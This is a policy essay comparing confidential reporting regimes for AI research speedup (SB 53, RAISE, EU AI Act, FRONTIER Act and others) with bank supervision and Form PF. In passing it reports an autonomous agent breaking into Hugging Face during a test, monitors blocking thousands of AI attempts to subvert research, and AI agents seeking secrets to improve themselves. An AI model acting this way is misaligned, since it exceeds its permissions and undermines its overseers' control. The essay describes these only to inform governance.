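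The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. Faster research is not on this list, so a company that doubled the pace of its research could truthfully leave that out of its summary, unless it judged that the faster pace made one of the listed harms more likely.

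The law also sets no questions, units or format for the summary, so two companies' summaries may have little in common. A company can replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable" one by notifying the agency in writing.

The secrecy provisions are stricter. The agency must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Incident reports are due within 15 days, and the agency may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause allowing this does not mention the internal-use summaries.

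SB 53 does not let the agency order a developer to change anything based on what a summary contains. The CFTC was in a similar position in 1998, when it held Long-Term Capital Management's figures. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, such as failing to file.

From 1 January 2027 the agency must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The report need not include anything from the internal-use summaries, and the law requires no public account of the filings before that date. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published about a year after the law passed, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The federal bills already borrow much of the law's wording.

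### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a serious incident. The reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. That department already handles confidential examination reports and fined Goldman Sachs for misusing such material. Its staff should know more about protecting firms' secrets than the disaster officials who receive California's reports, though probably no more about AI research.

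Illinois has a frontier safety law too, SB 315.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A code of practice published in July 2025 details these duties. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each such model when they release it. They update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. Incident reports are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

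The code lists automating AI research and development among the capabilities that signatories should consider when they look for risks. This brings the subject into a confidential filing, but the filing covers what a model can do, which a company can assess without measuring how much faster its own research is going. The full report is also due when a company puts a model on the European market, so officials may learn little about a model that does research inside the company for months before release.

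Officials must protect trade secrets in these filings, but the filings are less protected from records requests than California's are. The Commission can refuse a request if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The Commission has much more power than California's emergency agency to act on the filings. It can demand further information, test a model itself and, since August 2026, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

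### The federal scheme that never started

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed requiring quarterly reports from AI developers. A company would have had to notify the bureau if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, planned to do so within six months, or owned a very large computing cluster. The bureau would then have sent questions about training, security, ownership of the model and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to reply. The topics did not include research speedup.

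The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which restricts the release of confidential information that the government collects under it, and on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. Form PF has been more durable because it rests on a statute, which a president cannot revoke.

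### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill closest to Form PF is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since rewritten it, but the July text is the fullest example of how a federal filing might work.

The bill would create a new post, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. At least every three months, large frontier developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model above California's computing threshold and has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Developers could propose a different schedule, but the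 Under Secretary would have to agree to it, which California does not require. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's, so it would not cover a research speedup either.

The Under Secretary would have to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, but other clauses leave them less well protected than Form PF filings:

- The bill's only exemption from FOIA covers the reports of outside assessors, described below. To withhold a quarterly summary, the Under Secretary would have to use FOIA's general exemption for confidential business information and be ready to defend the refusal in court.
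- Any state attorney general could opt in to receive the summaries and incident reports. If twelve did, copies would sit in thirteen government offices. The Under Secretary may write rules for sending them securely, but the bill does not exempt the copies from state public records laws. By contrast, every agency that receives a Form PF filing must protect it to the SEC's standard.
- The bill forbids false statements in the reports that developers publish with new models, but not specifically in the confidential summaries. A developer that lied in one could still face prosecution under the general law against false statements to federal agencies.

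The Under Secretary could not easily turn the quarterly internal-use summary into a speedup filing either. The bill lets the Under Secretary set formats for all filings and add questions to incident reports by regulation, but no clause allows new questions in the summaries.

Outside assessors are a more promising route. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". It would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would report to the Under Secretary and the company at least every six months. Its work would cover internal use. Licence applicants would have to submit their planned metrics and methods, so the Under Secretary could ask them how they would measure research speedup. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that outsiders can do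 this.

This arrangement resembles a bank examination, except that a private firm conducts it. Bank examination reports are confidential, but an AI company would have to publish its assessor's report within 30 days, with sensitive parts redacted. Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction too broad could have the Under Secretary review it.

The Secretary of Commerce could use the reports to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. The SEC has no comparable power over a hedge fund's borrowing. A filing that showed only that research was going twice as fast would not justify a suspension, because the Secretary would have to connect the speed to one of the listed harms.

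The bill also has a version of Form PF's threshold problem. The Under Secretary would review the coverage thresholds every two years but could only raise them, not lower them. Raising them makes sense for revenue, as it does for fund assets. The computing power threshold may need to be lowered, because companies keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and a dangerous model could one day be trained with fewer than 10^26.

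### What counts as an incident

A July 2026 break-in shows how much definitions matter. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the break-in happened during an internal test that prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking, and that it involved an unreleased model.

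SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so that clause would not have made the break-in reportable. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, and under it OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But it excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to other parties, so it probably would not have applied to the break-in.

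The same difficulty would affect a count of attempts by AI systems to subvert research, one of the four candidate metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. Under the FRONTIER Act, deception aimed at the developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Few of the 21,000 actions that Anthropic's monitor blocked in August would probably qualify. The Under Secretary's annual report to Congress and the president, due from 2028, would therefore describe a handful of serious events but not show whether subversion was becoming more common.

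### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Of the bills whose full text is public, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals most directly with research speedup. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, which would give covered developers seven days to report certain events and capabilities. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which developers and models it covered. Reportable items include evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate the research and development of advanced AI, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

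The word "unprompted" may exclude most of the existing evidence, because almost all AI research work starts with a person's instruction, even at the level Anthropic calls "leads". METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is also for a company whose staff direct the models. If "unprompted" only means "without special coaxing in a test", much more evidence would qualify. A company's lawyers could defend either reading, and the Secretary would have to settle the question in guidance.

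The duty is also triggered by an event, so it would not produce a series of figures. A developer would describe the capability once and update the report when it had important new information, but would not have to give a multiple, a share of work or a confidence interval. The duty resembles Form PF's 72-hour reports without the quarterly filings. It would help officials notice a sudden change, but if research sped up by a few per cent a month, there might never be a clear date to report. The Secretary could fix much of this without a new law, since the bill allows extra information in each report and new categories of reportable activity.

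The secrecy clauses are the strongest in any of the AI bills. The reports would be exempt from FOIA and from state and local records laws. A company that handed over a lawyer's memo would keep legal privilege over it, as a bank does when it gives one to its supervisor. The Secretary could share reports with other agencies, including intelligence agencies, which would have to follow the same limits.

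The Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report that revealed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill sets a 30-day limit for informing Congress of other reports, but as drafted the limit seems to apply only to supplemental ones. An initial report that a model was speeding up research might therefore never reach Congress unless the company updated it.

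### What a bar on regulatory use leaves

The bill bars federal, state and local governments from using the reports to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The reports also cannot be used as evidence against the developer in court. These protections are presumably meant to make companies willing to report bad news promptly. Congress used similar wording in 2022, when it required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks.

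Suppose a developer reports that its models now choose, run and analyse most of its experiments, and that it can no longer review all the results. The Commerce Department could tell the intelligence agencies, warn other companies about a danger and demand records to check that the report was complete. It could fine the developer up to $2 million a day for failing to report properly. It could not use the report as evidence in a lawsuit against the developer, or to justify a rule requiring that developer to have people review more of the results.

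However, the bar has a large exception for using a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. Evidence of faster AI research is reportable only if the developer thinks it could have serious implications for one or the other, so nearly every such report would seem to fall within the exception. A government lawyer could argue that an order to slow down would prevent a risk, and the developer's lawyer could reply that it is plainly regulation.

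The exception lets the department use information but gives it no new powers, so an official would still need a separate law to restrict a model. If Congress passed only this bill, the department could know that a company's research was speeding up dangerously but have no legal means of slowing it.

The same bar would have prevented some of the best-documented uses of financial data. The SEC could still have settled with the 13 advisers who repeatedly failed to file Form PF, because the bill allows enforcement of the reporting duty. But its examiners could not have used an adviser's filing to cite faults that the adviser must fix. Bank supervision could hardly work under such a rule, because examiners collect information to make banks change.

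### The clauses side by side

The table sets the two financial models beside SB 53 and the two House bills. The FRONTIER Act column describes the July text.

| | Bank examination findings (CSI) | Form PF (section 204(b)) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the document | Government examiners | The adviser | The developer | The developer, plus a licensed assessor at the largest | The developer |
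| How often | Usually every 12 or 18 months | Quarterly or annually, plus 72-hour reports | Every three months or on the developer's own schedule, plus incidents | Every three months or on an agreed schedule, plus incidents | Within seven days of an event |
| Public records requests | The agency may refuse | Exempt | Exempt | Only assessors' material is specifically exempt | Exempt, including under state law |
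| Sharing | With other agencies, without losing legal privilege | With FSOC and agencies that protect it equally | Incident reports, with state and federal bodies | With state attorneys general who opt in | With other federal agencies, under the same limits |
| May the firm publish it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it must publish assessors' reports with redactions | Yes |
| Use against the firm | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only to enforce the law's own duties | Yes, including emergency orders | Barred, with a safety exception |
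| Regular official summary | Number and assets of troubled banks | Quarterly industry statistics | Annual report on incidents | Annual report on incidents | None |

Unlike the SEC's quarterly statistics, none of the AI summaries would cover the regular filings. The public would learn something about incidents but not how the industry as a whole uses AI in research, which the aggregates proposed by Chan and colleagues would show.

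### Bills that would need a speedup figure

Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would require AI developers to disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that largely builds its own successors, and submit to audits of it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) attribute this to Politico in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* and add that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The new version would override only weaker state laws, so a state could still require figures that the federal government did not.

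Two other proposals appeared at about the same time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing regime that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It ranks the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, as the strongest of the new bills. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that already works with developers voluntarily, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

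Such a limit cannot work without an agreed measure of speed. If the office capped growth at 1.5 times an earlier rate, Anthropic would have exceeded the limit under METR's central estimate of 1.9 but complied under the lowest alternative estimate of 1.1. The company would have a strong incentive to argue for the method that produced the lower estimate.

California may face a similar problem. Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended that the state gain the authority to cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations. To enforce a cap, the state would need reliable figures on how companies divide their computing power, but a company near the limit could try to stay under it by classifying its research agents' work as something else.

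| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Is research speedup covered? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Only if the company thinks it adds to a listed risk |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No figure required |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Whether a model can automate AI research, but no figure |
| Commerce Department proposal of 2024 | Never finalised | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Pending | As in SB 53, though assessors could measure it |
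| FRONTIER Act, rewritten | Pending | Disclosure and audit of recursive self-improvement |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Pending | Evidence of material acceleration, but no figure |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Limits on the growth of capabilities, which would need a figure |

Other proposals would give officials different information. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would make "unsafe recursive self-improvement" a reportable incident, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency access to models and to information about their training before release. A draft Anthropic shared with members of Congress would have developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes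 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would also require outside evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours.

The Trump administration has so far relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies could ask those auditors to measure research speedup, and the government could ask to see the results.

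None of the bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If the president signed it in January 2027, the evaluators would arrive in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

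## Do the reasons for secrecy carry over to AI research speedups?

Financial regulators keep firms' data secret because publication could start runs, expose trading positions, discourage candour or give away trade secrets. Some of these reasons depend on features of banks and funds that AI developers lack. AI raises two further worries, that foreign states will steal the data and that companies will speed up when they learn how fast a competitor is moving.

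### Runs

A person who decides alone can't, on average, do worse by having more information, because she can always ignore it. This result, which the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951, is the simplest argument for publishing everything. Goldstein and Sapra (2013) explain in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* that it does not settle whether to publish banks' results, because banks change what they do when they expect publication, and depositors watch each other as well as the bank.

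They illustrate the danger with a model by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. Each person has a private estimate of a bank's health and also sees a published one. She wants to be right, but she also wants to do what other people do, because staying in a bank that everyone else is leaving is costly. The weight she gives the published estimate is

α / (α + β(1 − *r*))

where α is the precision of the published estimate, β is the precision of her own, and *r*, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about matching other people. Suppose her own estimate is three times as precise as the published one (α = 1, β = 3). If she cares only about being right, *r* is 0 and she gives the published estimate a weight of 25%. If *r* is 0.8, she gives it 62.5%, although it is no better than before.

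Argentina provided a real example in 1998, when its public credit registry began to cover 540,000 borrowers who each owed less than $200,000. Lenders that already had bad information about some of these borrowers learned nothing new, but they still cut lending to them after the announcement, presumably because they expected other lenders to pull out.

Goldstein and Sapra think overreaction is most likely when a bank has short-term debts, assets that are hard to sell, and many small creditors. An AI developer's shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't withdraw their money from the company. A bad report could make it harder for the developer to raise money, but this would happen over months rather than in a day. The fear of runs is therefore a poor reason to keep AI research figures secret.

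### The Hirshleifer effect

Publication can also destroy insurance, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971. Suppose two banks each lose an extra $20 million if their assets fall below $100 million. One bank's assets will turn out to be worth $120 million and the other's $90 million, but nobody knows which. If the banks agree in advance to share equally, each ends up with $105 million and avoids the extra loss. If a regulator announces the values first, the strong bank will refuse to share, and the weak one will end up with $70 million. Before the values are known, each bank can therefore expect an average of $95 million with publication and $105 million without it.

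The result changes if the assets are worth $105 million and $85 million. Sharing would then leave both banks at $95 million and cause two extra losses, while an announcement would save the stronger bank. Goldstein and Sapra infer that regulators should say little in good times and, in bad times, only enough to get the sharing started.

An agreement among AI developers to slow down together would work similarly to insurance. A company might sign if it feared it was behind, but refuse if a published ranking showed it was ahead. Secrecy would preserve only some of the uncertainty about who is ahead, because companies can already compare the models their rivals release.

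### Trading positions and short-term pressure

A trader who knows a hedge fund's positions can copy them or bet that the fund will soon have to sell. A rival who knows an AI company's research speedup has no comparable position to trade against.

Investor pressure is a more serious concern. Goldstein and Sapra describe a model in which managers choose between two projects that outsiders cannot tell apart. In an invented example, the quick project earns $6 million this year and $2 million next year, while the patient one earns $3 million and then $7 million. If the company reports only after the second year, its managers will choose the patient project, which earns more in total. If it reports every year and many shareholders plan to sell after the first report, managers may choose the quick one. Goldstein and Sapra cite evidence that companies that regularly issue quarterly earnings forecasts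 spend less on research than companies that issue them occasionally, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

A public quarterly speedup figure could create the same pressure. If investors took a high figure as a sign of success, a company could raise it by letting AI agents work with less human review, one of the practices officials would worry about. If the public took a high figure as a sign of danger, the company would have a reason to report a low one. This is probably the best of the arguments from finance for keeping individual companies' AI figures confidential, though confidentiality wouldn't remove the temptation to mislead the regulator.

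Goldstein and Sapra also warn that banks can "study to the test" and advise supervisors not to reveal their own models in full. An AI regulator could follow this advice by publishing test scores while keeping the tasks secret.

### Candour

Managers may tell officials less if they expect their answers to be published. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* argues that publication could make it harder for supervisors to collect information in routine annual examinations.

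*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, models how publishing results affects banks' honesty with their supervisor. In the model, a bank admits a weakness only if it expects leniency, so a supervisor that wants honest answers must sometimes require too little capital. A supervisor that publishes results must do more checking of its own and tends to require too much. Publication is better when the supervisor's own estimates are relatively inaccurate. An AI regulator's estimates of research speedups would be relatively inaccurate, since reasonable analyses of METR's data on Anthropic gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. But the model concerns banks whose lenders charge more when they expect the supervisor to be lenient, so it is only suggestive for AI.

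Candour also matters more for information that officials can't easily check. They could compare a company's reported use of computing power with its logs, but they would depend on goodwill to hear from an engineer that nobody on her team understands the code any more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish figures on productivity and human oversight of AI agents, but that none of these figures measures whether staff understand the work.

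Neither company has proposed a level at which its figures would trigger limits on its research. The companies may be open partly because the figures have no consequences, and they might be less frank with a regulator that could slow them down. Promises of confidentiality would then matter more than they do now.

### Trade secrets and foreign states

Goldstein and Sapra mostly set aside the complaint that publication helps competitors, because what one company loses its rivals gain, and the net loss to society may be small or nil. This reasoning may not fit AI as well. If rivals could copy research at once, companies would have less reason to pay for it. The gain might also go to a developer with weaker safety controls, or to a hostile government.

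However, a speedup figure reveals little that anyone could copy. Anthropic let METR publish its speedup estimate of 1.9 but redacted much of the evidence about the causes. A rival could tell from the estimate that something was working, but not what it was.

IFP argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand most industry-level technical metrics, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies do not know about. It also expects spying to increase, because automation will make companies' models and research advances more valuable to intelligence services, rivals, and AI agents trying to improve themselves. It wants the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency to help companies defend themselves. These views are consistent if the secrets worth stealing are methods and models rather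 than industry-level metrics. However, IFP offers no direct evidence of what Chinese companies know.

### Would rivals speed up?

A foreign government or a competing company could react to a speedup figure without stealing anything. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to adopt a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. In the model, states that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close compete harder. Races in which a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning are usually more dangerous. By this reasoning, publishing speedups would be safest when one developer had a clear lead.

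In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. Highly hostile rivals may show less restraint. Both models concern states, whereas American AI companies answer to the same courts and could make enforceable agreements if the law allowed it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some experimental evidence. It paired participants in a game where each repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In one of the fuller statistical models, players who had just seen their opponent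 choose Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing it themselves. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more than players who were ahead, though this result was less robust.

Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether the maximum risk or a player's attitude to risk changed behaviour, but the data supported neither idea. They found the effects of rivalry in a later, exploratory analysis of 338 people. Players could always see what their opponent had done, so the experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have made them more careful.

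Secrecy can also alarm rivals. Suppose a developer believes that a competitor's research is moving at between one and four times its old speed, and plans for four to be safe. A published figure of 1.9 would give it a reason to relax, while 3.5 would confirm its fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

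The Morris and Shin model may describe developers better than their customers, because each developer wants to keep up with the others. A rough published estimate of the speedup could then influence all of them more than its accuracy justifies, which is a reason to publish it with its margin of error and not too often. But Goldstein and Sapra note that the model's conclusion can reverse when society benefits from people acting alike. If several companies would slow down only if the others did, a public figure might help them slow down together. There is only weak evidence that publication would make rivals more reckless, or that it would calm them.

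### Who should see the figures?

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by GovAI, argues for something close to bank supervision. By law, companies would have to accept supervision before training a model above some threshold of computing power. Officials would start with regular reports, and could then ask for documents, question staff and sit in on meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills thinks this suits a field where detailed rules would soon be out of date.

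Wills himself acknowledges that supervisors may defer to companies that could hire them at much higher salaries, use their discretion arbitrarily, gradually widen their remit, or become a target for hackers. His full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore recommends supervision only where no other approach can work, the stakes outweigh the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. He believes AI meets all three conditions. The record at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors knew of many problems and acted slowly, casts the most doubt on the third.

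Some advocates go further and want a permanent team watching each developer, as regulators have for the largest banks and nuclear power plants. Companies learn to satisfy a predictable form without changing much, and an official who visits once a year may never understand how a complicated company works. The most serious dangers may also arise between model releases, while a company is using a new model internally. The advocates accept that closeness makes officials more likely to adopt the company's point of view. Their remedies include moving staff between companies every few years, cooling-off periods, and examining the same issue at several companies at once.

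*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is the proposal closest to confidential bank supervision and Form PF. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would file confidential reports on research automation every quarter, and again within four business days of a material change. A team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks would examine their safety practices.

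The filing ARI proposes would focus on figures that officials can audit, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI outputs checked by a person. Companies' own estimates of how many hours of human research the AI replaces would only supplement these figures. The government would publish an annual report on the industry, and companies would publish summaries of their safety and oversight figures. ARI's proposal would exempt the filings from FOIA and penalise false statements, but a truthful disclosure would not by itself lead to a penalty.

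*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also favours standard reports to governments. An intelligence explosion is AI progress that feeds on itself and accelerates radically. The paper proposes sending the reports to outside auditors too, and suggests public funding for organisations that can do the measuring.

IFP generally prefers publication because it thinks the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. It notes that OpenAI published details of how it trained GPT-3 in 2020 and Google published detailed research on training in 2022, and it wants companies to return to that norm. But it opposes a law requiring them to publish these metrics. It would limit mandatory publication to matters such as risk management and let some very sensitive information go only to the government.

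The weak point in IFP's position is that companies have little reason to publish unflattering figures voluntarily. IFP complains that much of the crucial information stays inside the companies. Its partial solution is to place government staff inside them, which would again give officials knowledge that the public lacks.

Other critics distrust the people who would receive the data. A commentary from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warns that AI companies have a clear conflict of interest in shaping the rules that govern them, and asks for input from academics and civil society. Secrecy makes that input harder to give, because outsiders cannot challenge a company's account of figures they have not seen.

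A government could also exploit information that only it has. It could favour one company when awarding contracts, or pressure a company for political reasons, and the public would have no figures to check its explanation against. IFP wants to avoid creating "a new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused", for example by concentrating power in a few companies. ARI says the Trump administration regularly blocks model releases on criteria it has not specified. If so, confidential filings would give the same officials more information to use in unexplained decisions. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the order would stay in force while the courts considered the request. The whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

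Publication also disciplines the regulator. When the Federal Reserve planned in 2020 to withhold individual banks' results from an analysis of the pandemic's effects, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti replied in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that "the main point of a supervisory stress test is disclosure". Goldstein and Sapra attribute much of the success of the 2009 stress tests to supervisors announcing beforehand what a bank needed to pass and what would happen if it failed. An AI regulator could likewise publish its thresholds and planned responses while keeping each company's figures confidential.

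### What a bank-style rule would do to investors, staff and researchers

A bank's shareholders may not see its examination report. Suppose an AI regulator adopted the same rule, then privately concluded that a publicly traded developer could no longer review its AI agents' work. The regulator tells the company to use its newest model less for research, which will delay the next product. The company could announce the delay and publish its own records, but it could not say that the regulator had intervened. Investors might assume that the delay was due to ordinary engineering problems. Executives who sold shares in the meantime would know something that the buyers did not. Securities law forbids a company to mislead its investors, so the company's lawyers would have to write an announcement that was accurate but left out the main reason for the delay.

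Bank regulators reduce this problem by publishing formal enforcement orders, but they keep informal criticism secret. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders did not know about its 31 open supervisory findings. Dailey, Taylor and Woodward, lawyers who advise banks, explain that a bank must currently give the FDIC a written request showing good cause before it shares findings with outsiders, and that the FDIC answers within 20 working days. The FDIC's proposed exceptions would help merger partners, who can sign confidentiality agreements, but not ordinary investors, because a listed company can't sign one with everyone who might buy its shares.

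Form PF lets advisers publish their own filings, which avoids most of this conflict. A developer under a similar rule could give investors the same information it gave the government. It might publish only its good quarters, so the rule could require any company that released one figure to release the whole series and its method.

ARI takes its four-day deadline from Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce major events to investors. ARI's version would be confidential, so a company might report a sudden jump in automation to the regulator without telling shareholders. The company's lawyers would have to decide quickly whether the event also called for a public announcement.

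A bank-style rule would also bind employees, who often own shares. An engineer could not tell a journalist that the regulator had found her company's oversight inadequate, though under a narrow rule she could still describe what she had seen herself. Being able to do so matters because staff have been an important source of warnings. IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, and a bill in Congress would extend such protection. A secrecy rule would need to state that it did not override these protections. It could also let companies show findings to members of Congress in confidence, as Senator Hagerty has asked for banks.

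Outside researchers could lose even more. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic. If its work had been an official examination, the report could have belonged to the agency, and METR would have needed permission to release any of it. Form PF's research programme would be a better model, since it let economists with access to the filings publish findings that did not identify any fund.

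### Do the practical conditions match?

| | Bank supervision | Form PF | AI research metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | More than 8,500 institutions with CAMELS ratings | 3,999 advisers | About seven leading US developers |
| Unit | Dollars, plus ratings from 1 to 5 | Dollars | No agreed unit for speedup |
| Staff | Career examiners, though their numbers have lagged behind the banks' growth | Analysts and economists | Mostly still to hire |
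| Reporting lag | Little at the largest banks, which have permanent teams; 12 or 18 months between examinations at most others | Usually 60 to 120 days after the period ends | Could be days if officials had access to company logs |
| Power to act | Demands, orders and fines | Examinations and enforcement, but no general power over borrowing | No US law limits research speed |

The small number of firms favours supervision, because a few teams could cover the whole industry. It also suits the approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which proposes that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A research speedup is a property of a company, and may come from many models working together.

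Staff would cost little by the standards of the industry. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have at least 184 people and $84 million a year, or about $457,000 a person including all its other costs. That would be about 26 people for each of the seven developers if they did nothing else, but the centre would have many other duties. The Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banking companies in 2014. Wills hopes the chance to wield public authority will attract experts whom the government can't afford to pay at industry rates.

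The reporting lag is a bigger obstacle. A large hedge fund adviser's quarterly figures can be two months old when the SEC receives them. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led grew by roughly four percentage points a month between February and August, so a filing with the same lag would have been about eight points out of date when it arrived. ARI's four-day reports would help with sudden changes. In IFP's most worrying scenario, jumps as large as the one that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model arrive every week or every day. A quarterly form would be useless then, and officials would need people or software inside the company.

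Even up-to-date figures would not show officials what to do. *Comprehension Audits* finds that Chan and colleagues do not clearly specify what value of any automation metric would indicate excessive risk. Their defect rates also reveal a problem only after it has entered the company's work.

IFP would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write guidelines in advance. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to wider use of existing models. According to *Comprehension Audits*, Lifland and co-authors propose requiring companies to wait before using a new model for AI research. Officials could enforce that rule without measuring a speedup.
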